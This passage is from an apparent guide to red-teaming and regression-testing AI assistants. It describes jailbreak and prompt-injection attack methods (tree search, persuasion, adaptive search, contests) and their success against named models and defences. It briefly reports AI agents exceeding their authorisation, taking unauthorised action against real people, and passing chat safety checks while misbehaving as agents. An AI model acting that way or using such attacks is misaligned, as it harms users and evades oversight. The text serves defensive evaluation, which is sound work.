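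Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, measured how often this happens in two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if more than one person reported it. In stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's were rediscovered. The real rate is probably higher, because criminals don't report the flaws they find, and bounty programmes typically pay nothing for duplicates, which gives researchers little reason to report a flaw they suspect someone else has already reported.

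Flaws in development releases, which mostly testers use, seem easier to find. In Chromium, about six and a half times as many outsiders reported flaws in stable releases as in development releases. Repairs to stable releases also took about six and a half times as long (81 days on average, compared with 12), which left more time for rediscovery. Yet the rediscovery rate was only twice the 4.3% seen in development releases. In Firefox, the rate was higher in development releases, at 12.4%, than in stable ones, although fewer outsiders were reporting flaws. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers find and remove many of the easy flaws before release.

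Rediscoveries also cluster soon after the first report. Among unfixed Chromium flaws, the daily chance of rediscovery fell approximately as *t*^−0.7, where *t* is now the number of days since the first report. By day 30 it was about a tenth of its day-one value. In Firefox it fell slightly more slowly. This is probably because there are a limited number of easy flaws, which several people find at about the same time, and a larger number of hard ones that may stay hidden for years. An organisation that receives the same report from three strangers in a week should assume that an attacker could find the flaw just as easily.

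However, bounty hunters and attackers don't look for quite the same things. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those that outsiders reported. These numbers are small and depend on how researchers identify exploitation. In an earlier study, Sivagnanam and colleagues counted 170 exploited Chromium flaws by searching the comments on bug reports for phrases such as "zero day". But even the smaller set shows that a drop in bounty hunters' reports need not mean that attackers are finding fewer flaws.

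### Whether fewer reports mean a safer system

Suppose the company's bounty brings in 12 valid reports in its first month and three in its sixth. The number of reports depends on how many people search, how long they search, how much they find per hour and whether they report it, so a manager could easily present the drop as progress when it might not be.

The simplest alternative explanation is that people have left. If 60 people attacked the assistant in the first month and 15 in the sixth, then they found an average of 0.2 flaws each in both months, and the assistant is no harder to break. Reports might fall by half if just two or three of the company's best testers went on holiday, because a few people can account for much of the total. According to Walshe and Simpson, the top 100 users on HackerOne had submitted 40,690 of its nearly 72,000 vulnerability reports.

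Testers may also leave because the pay has become less attractive, which can happen when another programme raises its rewards. Google received six Tier 0 reports, which concern its most sensitive systems, in the 18 months before July 2024. Higher rewards then brought in 20 in six months. An executive who looked only at the first six might have concluded that those systems had very few flaws left. Wang and colleagues had no data on how many flaws existed at each date, so Google's engineers may have introduced many new ones that summer. It seems more likely that many of the flaws had been there for some time and that the earlier rewards had been too low to make finding them worthwhile.

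Researchers can also sell the flaws they find to someone other than the company. Brokers offer far more than bounties do, but only for a few kinds of flaw. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the comparison group. They suggest that banks may have better security, or that criminals may pay so well for flaws in banks that some people who find them never report them. Either would reduce the number of reports, so a low number doesn't establish that banks are more secure.

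Now suppose that 60 equally skilled people searched for the same number of hours in both months, for the same pay, and still found 12 flaws the first time and three the second. This is evidence that the assistant has become harder to break, and an attacker with only an afternoon is now more likely to give up. But the company still doesn't know whether few flaws remain or many remain that take longer to find. The difference matters if an attacker has several months and a good reason to continue. The browser data suggest that a long tail of hard-to-find flaws is normal.

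A company can prevent much of this confusion by recording, along with the number of reports, how many people were active, roughly how many hours they spent, what they could earn and how that compared with rival programmes. This is difficult in a bounty because strangers come and go, but easier in a retest, where the company can hire testers of similar skill for the same number of hours each time. Estimating how many flaws remain takes further methods, which rely on a record of effort.

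### What carries over to models that change

All of these studies concern conventional software, and none measured how discovery slows in a language model. The findings that depend on how people search should still apply fairly well to AI systems. Testers will probably try the attacks they already know first, so a newly opened test of an AI system should also begin with a surge of discoveries. Individual testers will run out of ideas, so a company that hires the same two people for every retest should expect less from them each time, whether or not the system has improved. Skilled people will choose the programs with better rewards. The exact numbers, such as the exponent of 0.4 and the elasticity of 0.2, come from particular markets at particular times, and we have no good reason to expect the same ones for AI.

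The numbers may also be going out of date for software. Google's data end in December 2024, and Wang and colleagues expect AI bug-finding tools to change the market considerably. Such tools could produce a new surge of finds in a system that nobody has changed, because flaws that used to take a week of skilled work to find might take an hour.

Models probably differ most from other software in how updates change them. Much of what testers learned about an old version of a browser still applies to the new one. Retraining can alter a model well beyond the purpose of the update, so it may reset the discovery curve more completely than a browser update does.

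The same formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the company replaces the model behind its assistant every 13 weeks and the curve restarts from the same height each time. Each version would yield (13/52)^0.6, or about 44%, of the finds that a single unchanged version would yield in a year. Four versions would yield about 1.7 times as many finds as one, even with the same crowd and no decline in the quality of the models. Reports would fall by nearly two-thirds during each version's life and then jump back, so anyone who looked only at weeks two to 13 would see a steady improvement that didn't last. About half of each version's finds would come in its first four weeks, compared with 21% for a system that stayed the same all year. The case for testing soon after a change is therefore stronger for a system that changes often.

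This calculation probably exaggerates, because each version of a model has something in common with the last. Some old attacks will still work, and testers can try them all on the first day, which would make the surge earlier and sharper. Developers can also train a new version to resist attacks that worked on the last one, which would make the surge smaller. A company could measure its own discovery curve by recording the date of every find and the hours testers spent on each version. After three or four updates, it would know whether discovery starts again with each version, which would be more useful to it than any exponent from HackerOne.

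Bug bounty findings about rediscovery are harder to apply to AI systems. When two people report the same browser flaw, they have found the same mistake in the same code, and one repair usually deals with both reports. But two people who get the assistant to forward a confidential email may have used different wording, languages and excuses, and no line of code shows whether they found one flaw or two. If the company counts every wording as a new flaw, it will see almost no rediscovery and wrongly conclude that attackers are unlikely to find what its testers found. If it groups attacks by technique, as the organisers of the email contest did with their 12 families, it can at least count how many testers found each technique independently. It can then expect attackers to start with the techniques that many testers found.

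## Deciding which changes call for a retest

Testers can expect to find new weaknesses soon after an update, but the developers of a system like the email assistant may edit its system prompt twice in a week, and most companies couldn't afford a full red-team exercise after every edit. The company needs to decide how much retesting each change calls for. It can't judge this by how large the change looks, because even a minor update can make a model much easier to break.

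### A minor update that weakened a model

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, and Fable 5.1, which is a minor update to Fable 5. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety, and four families of automated attack:

- In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, a scoring model rates the responses, and the attacking model develops the most promising versions further.
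- In iterative refinement, the attacking model rewrites a single prompt after each refusal.
- In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback.
- Static disguises, such as encoding the text or splitting it up, follow fixed templates.

Five models from five vendors judged every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the response harmful. Only the tree search and persuasion attacks ran in full against all three models, so the fair comparison covers those two, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

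| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all requests | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, criminal and economic requests | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |
| Both attacks, cybersecurity requests | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Both attacks, child-safety requests | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

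Fable 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, but the update to Fable 5.1 made it less resistant than Opus 4.8. Most of the decline came from persuasion attacks, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1.

The weak points also differed between models. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded most often on phishing and ransomware (26.7% of attempts) and on developing exploits (21.9%), where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1's worst subject was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 was the best overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. The update that weakened Fable 5.1 against persuasion also nearly halved the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests, from 10.2% to 5.5%. A company that compared only the totals would miss these differences and might choose the wrong model for what its assistant does.

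Part of the loss comes from fewer refusals. Fable 5 answered 56% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 answered 76%. Among answered attempts, the success rate of tree search rose modestly, from 9.7% against Fable 5 to 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The rate for persuasion rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, so Franco regards persuasion as the real regression. The distinction matters less to an operator, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed whatever the reason.

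The comparison is imperfect because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacking model. Both attackers were open Qwen models that no longer refused harmful requests, but the second was newer. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had stayed the same. Franco argues that a better attacker can't explain the whole result, because it should have gained about equally with both methods and should not have done worse on child safety. This argument has some force, but persuasion allows only one try, so the attacker's writing skill may matter more there than in tree search, where later tries can make up for a poor first one.

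The scoring model that steered the tree search changed too, and the panel saw only the responses the scorer had flagged. The panel confirmed 94% of the flags in the tree search against Fable 5.1, compared with 60% against Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter and missed more successes, in which case the study understates how well tree search worked on Fable 5.1. Franco stands by the direction of the change but not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so. A company can avoid the same doubt by running its old attacking model against the new version before switching to a better attacker.

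The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many judges must agree. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 comes out slightly easier to break, but Fable 5 is the most resistant under every rule. The study also left out the system prompts and filters that protect deployed products, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The rates are therefore a poor guide to any system in use today, but they are still a good reason not to assume that one version's test result applies to the next.

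### Whether newer models usually resist better

Other comparisons had mixed results. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 hostile prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were easier to break than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models were harder. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested the same four newer models and compared them with the previous generation on a shared set of prompts. Attack success rates fell in three of the four families, including GPT, where the rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%.

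The two studies therefore disagree about whether GPT-5 was an improvement. Ford and colleagues used 17 human raters in the first round and 12 in the second, so some of the rise they found might be due to a difference in how strict the raters were. They also found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often.

Broader comparisons are more reassuring. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour differs less between generations of one model family than between families. Most updates probably do no harm, but it isn't possible to identify the harmful ones from the version number alone.

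Published scores are also hard to compare over time. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe responses by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier release. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, warns against interpreting the difference as progress in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed. The same warning applies to a company that replaces its attacks and scoring method in the same month as its model.

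### Six classes of change

A change can affect a system's resistance to attack if it alters the model's computation, the data it receives, the actions it can take, or the checks on its inputs and outputs. Other changes, such as a new colour scheme, need no retest. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort vulnerabilities by the part of the system where they arise, and sorting changes in a similar way gives six classes.

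| Class of change | What could break | Least retest that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a new model version, fine-tuning, or compression to save money | Any refusal, including in areas unrelated to the update | The whole fixed suite, scored by category, plus a short adaptive attack |
| Instructions: the system prompt, examples, output format or reasoning setting | Rules that depended on the old wording or setting | Stored attacks on each rule, run on the old and new configurations |
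| Filters: a new threshold, blocklist or classifier | Attacks that the old filter stopped now reach the model | Everything the old filter blocked, followed through to the final action |
| Tools and permissions | A successful attack can do more harm, perhaps over several steps | Attacks over several steps that aim at each new action |
| Data sources | Hidden instructions arrive by a new route, or users see documents they shouldn't | A hostile document in each new source, and a request from a user without permission |
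| Provider's silent update | Possibly anything above that the provider controls | Daily probes, then the fixed suite if the probes shift |

These retests are minimums. If one reveals a loss, the company should test more widely. The number of attempts depends on how small a loss the company wants to detect.

Researchers have the most evidence about changes to a model's weights, much of it about fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) helps explain how by examining what happens when developers train a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse. Under some conditions, the model also becomes more willing to answer harmful ones. A company that fine-tuned its assistant to accept genuine invoices it had been rejecting would be doing something similar.

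Checking the training data doesn't remove the need for a retest. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that filters designed to catch harmful examples tend to miss harmless ones that weaken a model's safeguards. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) weakened safeguards with innocent-looking preference data, using a training method that commercial services offer. Each example in preference data marks one answer as better than another. The attack was designed to weaken the models, so ordinary business data will probably do less damage.

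Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, while correct advice had far less effect. An average over all the test questions would have hidden the change, because only some kinds of behaviour changed. Franco's results are another reason to score the suite by category.

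One of Kaplan's two models reasons step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until about 90% of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. These were small models that Kaplan had altered on purpose, but operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money. They should retest when they do, even though the weights are the same. After fine-tuning, they should test with reasoning both on and off.

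Evidence about instructions is thinner. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by Dickson on nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, and the rate doubled when the prompt asked for a structured data format. System prompts can also change without proper approval. The version of Grok on the social network X had three such incidents in 2025, and its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. None of this measures how often a rewritten prompt weakens a system against attackers. But a stored suite costs little to run, so the company should run it on the old and new prompts to find out, even if a rule such as PCI DSS would let it call the edit insignificant.

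A filter can make a model look stronger than it is. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, two older attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's filters blocked the long prompts before they reached the model. Those failures don't show how the model would have responded. When the company loosens its filter to let invoices through, it should therefore rerun the attacks that the old filter stopped, because some will now reach the model.

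A model that gains new tools needs longer tests, because it may refuse a dangerous request at first and give in later. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents over many steps and found that the share of initial refusals that later turned into unsafe action ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60% for Mistral Large 3. A test that stops at the first refusal would count all of these as passes. Chat tests can also mislead. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan summarises, further safety training made a misaligned model look safe in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

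Agents can also exceed their permissions repeatedly. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and found that when an agent overstepped its authority in at least one run of a task, it did so in about 85% of that task's runs on average. A few runs of each task should reveal most such problems. Neither study compared an agent before and after it gained a tool, so they show what to test for but not how often a new tool causes problems.

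The risk from a new data source depends on who can write to it. If only the finance team can add files to the company's document store, an attacker needs an insider or a stolen account, but if suppliers can upload files, the attacker only needs to pose as one. Testers should plant a hostile document and then ask the assistant an ordinary question that leads it to retrieve the document, because a direct question about the file would skip the search step. They should also check that the assistant doesn't reveal files to staff who lack permission to open them.

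The company with the email assistant has made four changes, each in a different class: a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a looser filter and a document store. Testing each change separately could miss a serious problem. For example, some attacks might get past the new prompt and the looser filter together, even though the old version of either would have stopped them. The company should run the four minimum retests on the system with all the changes in place. If the system has become less resistant to attack, the company can undo the changes one at a time on a copy to find the cause.

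### Detecting changes that the provider doesn't announce

Most companies rent a model from a provider and can't inspect its weights. Their first protection against unnoticed model changes is a pinned version, a dated or numbered model name that is supposed to keep referring to the same model. The provider can switch a general name to a newer version.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle conversations that could feed delusions, compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, which kept the same name between them. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so the change of benchmark probably doesn't explain the reversal. The study didn't measure resistance to attacks, but in a model that changed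 this much, that resistance may well have changed too.

Pinning a version helps, but a provider can point even a numbered name to a different model. In January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one numbered Mistral model to a different model and announced the change in its public changelog. Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model can also change its responses. In 2025, such faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

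A customer can look for such changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. These endpoints return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several words next. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over 24 readings and flagged only very large differences.

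Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Hourly checks with the method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

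A later method needs only ordinary answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which a model is almost exactly torn between two first words. Even a small change in the weights tends to break the tie. The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many very short random prompts three times each, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, and keep five prompts that produce more than one answer.
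2. Send each of the five 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
3. Every day, send each prompt three more times and compare the answers with the record.

Some arithmetic shows why one prompt isn't enough. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row on a quarter of days. For all five prompts to do this on the same day by chance has a probability of

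$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about once in three years. The team also required a difference to last at least four days, so a company that copied them would learn of a change a few days late. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints, one of which was Together AI's redirection. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Neither method shows whether the model has become easier or harder to attack. Random short prompts are also unlikely to reveal a change in a provider's filter, because the filter acts on suspicious text. The company should therefore add some stored attacks to its daily set, perhaps 20, including a few that succeed only some of the time, because their success rates are the most likely to shift.

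The company also needs to allow for chance differences between runs. In a 2023 study of ChatGPT's drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model. If the company runs 20 attacks a day and each has a 3% chance of a different outcome, at least one will differ on about 46% of days. Kaplan calls a comparison of a model with itself a null test. After a week or two of null tests, the company can set its alarm at a number of changed outcomes that would rarely occur by chance.

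The company can narrow down the cause of an alarm by sending the probes to the provider's model directly and to the complete assistant. If the responses from both have shifted, the provider has probably changed something. If only the assistant's responses have shifted, the company should look at its own prompt, filters and data. Either way, the next step is to run the whole fixed suite.

### Events outside the system

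A newly published attack can call for a retest even when neither the company nor its provider has changed anything. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers can adapt this kind of method to the goals that matter for their system, such as getting the assistant to send out a confidential file. They shouldn't assume the provider has already solved the problem. *For Research Purpose Only* found that a published attack still partly worked on a newer model, even after disclosure to developers and later model updates.

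An incident at another organisation can also justify a retest. During a routine security exercise in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The exercise compared seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. An operator who reads such a report should check whether its own system has the same kind of access as the agents did. If it does, testers should try to make the system act the same way. Otherwise, the operator only needs to record why it didn't retest.

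Attackers also benefit when they get access to better models. AISI tests models' hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that in May a newer version with the same name succeeded in six of ten, and also completed a second range that the first version had not completed.

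On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, also found that the newer model did better, with success on easy challenges rising from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%.

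Breaking into a network is different from tricking an email assistant, so these results don't show that prompt injection has become easier. They still matter to the company, because its filters, tools and document store are ordinary software that such a model could attack. A model that can plan and adapt over many steps may also be better at writing and revising hostile emails.

How soon most attackers will have such a model depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since anyone can download these and run them without the provider's safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was available to testers by September, so if the gap holds, an open model of similar strength would appear between about January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns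 that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Attackers are already using weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models against familiar weaknesses. The company can decide in advance that whenever a clearly stronger open-weight model appears, its testers will use it as the attacker and repeat the adaptive part of the test, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

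## Keeping a fixed test suite from going stale

Nearly all of these retests begin with stored attacks, such as the company's 400 launch emails. A stored suite gradually gets worse at finding flaws, so someone has to maintain it.

### How a suite wears out

Software testers knew about this problem decades before attacks on language models began. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called it the pesticide paradox, because every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with. He concluded that test suites become less effective because programmers learn from them. A programmer who is repeatedly told about one kind of mistake makes it less often, so tests for that mistake find fewer bugs. Good feedback speeds this up, so a suite loses its effectiveness faster with conscientious developers than with careless ones.

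Beizer thought the software really was improving in the meantime. This is less certain with a language model, because its developers may have blocked only the wording of an attack.

The company's suite might start to go stale when the developers fix the assistant against each of the four emails that worked at launch, perhaps with a new filter rule or an extra line in the system prompt. The other 396 emails had already failed, so the suite then contains no attacks that work.

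Stored attacks also end up in training data. Developers may add them on purpose, since an attack paired with the right response is useful for training, and published attacks can get in by accident. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* expects developers to increasingly set up their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which act as filters, and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. The study suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the filters' training data, although the new prompts may also have been harder.

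Once the attacks' success rate reaches zero, the suite can still reveal a loss of resistance, but it can't show an improvement or which of two defences is stronger. Old attacks often reach this point. In Franco's study, static disguises such as encoded text almost never worked. In *JailMeter*, newer models did better against published methods. Better safety training may explain this, but so may developers' familiarity with those methods, and rerunning the same attacks can't show which explanation is right.

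Meanwhile the system gains functions that the suite doesn't test, as the assistant did when the company connected the document store. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes the same gap in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added three kinds of attack goal missing from AgentDojo: running a malicious program on the user's computer, sending out the user's files in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to the user's contacts. They frequently got the agent to do all three.

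An outdated test suite can stay in use for years. According to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), researchers tested intrusion detectors on data sets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how much stored attacks can miss. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with stored attacks or with automated attacks they hadn't adapted to the defence.

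The team's own attacks all repeat one loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The team did this in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt bring it closer to the forbidden answer. The team considers them unreliable and used them against only one defence.
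- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets five tries per session and sees the response and a score after each. The team ran 32 sessions for each goal and used the scores to train the attacker further.
- In search, one language model rewrites earlier attacks, eight at a time, and another rates how close each came to success. A program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
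- In an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand, watched what the agent did and tried again.

The table gives the highest success rate of an automated attack on each defence. Success is counted by goal, except for Data Sentinel. The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it tries to protect the model | Best automated attack |
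|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text so the model attends to the user's request | Search, 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search, 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning, 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning, 100% |
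| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Reinforcement learning, 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Search, 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | Search, 90%, 94%, 90% and 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Sets a hidden task that an injected instruction would disrupt | Reinforcement learning, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
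| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | Search, 89% |

Meta SecAlign is the clearest example of how a defence can fit the stored attacks. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded 2% of the time. On tasks that Nasr and colleagues selected, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 5% of the time and their search 96%. Meta SecAlign is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so it can be compared with the original. Against the original, the standard attack succeeded on 35% of tasks and the search on 100%. The training therefore blocked most of the standard attack's successes but few of the search's, though it raised the median number of queries before the search's first success from 14 to 37.

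The standard attack on GPT-5 Mini failed every time, both without a defence and with each of the seven defences tested. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and on 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. An operator who relied on the standard attack would have had no way to choose among the defences.

These gaps probably exaggerate what a good fixed suite would miss. The stored attack in these comparisons was a single template, and several hundred varied attacks would surely have found more. The attackers also had advantages that many criminals lack. For example, they could see the detectors' confidence scores, and Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power because the aim was to learn whether anyone could break a defence, however much computing that took. But keeping the design secret would not have saved MELON, at least on Llama 3.3 70B, where the search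 succeeded on 76% of tasks without information about how MELON worked and on 95% with it. The search also usually needed few queries. The median for each combination of model and defence ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the tasks on which the search succeeded.

The team left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted text. These defences would have stopped most of the attacks by design, though they suit only some tasks. The results therefore do not prove that every possible defence fails.

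As a group, people did better than the automated search. Participants broke every challenge in the contest, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a failed search is weak evidence of safety, because participants succeeded in every scenario where the search failed.

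### Newly written attacks and adaptive follow-up

A government evaluation had found a similar gap nine months earlier. NIST tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a team that used only those attacks would have reported an improvement. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, banking and Slack.

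Setting tasks aside was a good precaution because it showed that the attackers hadn't simply tuned their wording to particular tasks. The update may still have been an improvement, since the older version might have done worse against the new attacks. But the 11% figure did not indicate what a capable attacker could achieve.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, compared stored prompts with adaptive tests on newer models. CART, a system from Microsoft Research, uses one model to write tests and another to judge the target's responses. It draws on 4,090 stored cases. In the static condition, the program sends a case to the target unchanged. In the adaptive condition, the test-writing model can use a case as raw material, together with the results so far. To choose the next kind of risk to test, CART usually draws a random number for each risk category *r*,

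$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* the number that exposed a failure, and then picks the category with the highest draw. A category with one failure in ten tests gets an average draw of 2/12, or about 17%. An untested category averages 50%, so CART soon gets round to it. A category that keeps producing failures also gets high draws, and CART spends much of its budget there.

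Adaptive testing found more failures than stored prompts did for every target that had results from both. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where the stored prompts found almost no failures. In a more detailed experiment with one target, Kimi K2.6, between 0% and 5.5% of the stored prompts led to a failure, depending on which of seven models judged the responses. Adaptive tests had failure rates between 8.1% and 77%, depending on which models wrote and judged them.

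These figures need more caution than the government's. CART concentrates its tests on weak spots, so its failure rate would be higher than that of evenly spread tests even if its prompts were no better. Many of its failures also don't involve attackers, since the categories include hallucination and excessive refusal. The two conditions had different goals as well. The comparison is good evidence that following up on failures finds more of them, but it can't show how stale a particular suite has become.

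### What a fixed suite is still good for

The 400 emails are still worth keeping. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), an international certification syllabus for software testers, repeats Beizer's warning but makes an exception for automated regression testing, where an old test is what the tester needs.

Stored attacks also take little compute and time to run. The company needs 400 queries to run its emails once. A search with a limit of 800 queries per goal could need as many as 16,000 for the same 20 goals, not counting calls to the models that write and score the attacks. The company can also send all its stored emails at once, whereas an adaptive attacker must see each result before planning the next attempt. The company can therefore run the suite after every edit to the system prompt and save adaptive testing for larger changes.

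A fixed suite also makes it easier to compare versions. If an email failed against the old assistant and works against the new one, the change can't be due to a more skilful attacker. Results from adaptive tests, by contrast, depend heavily on the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi as the target and changed only the model that wrote the tests, the average failure rate ranged from 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 58% with GPT-5.5.

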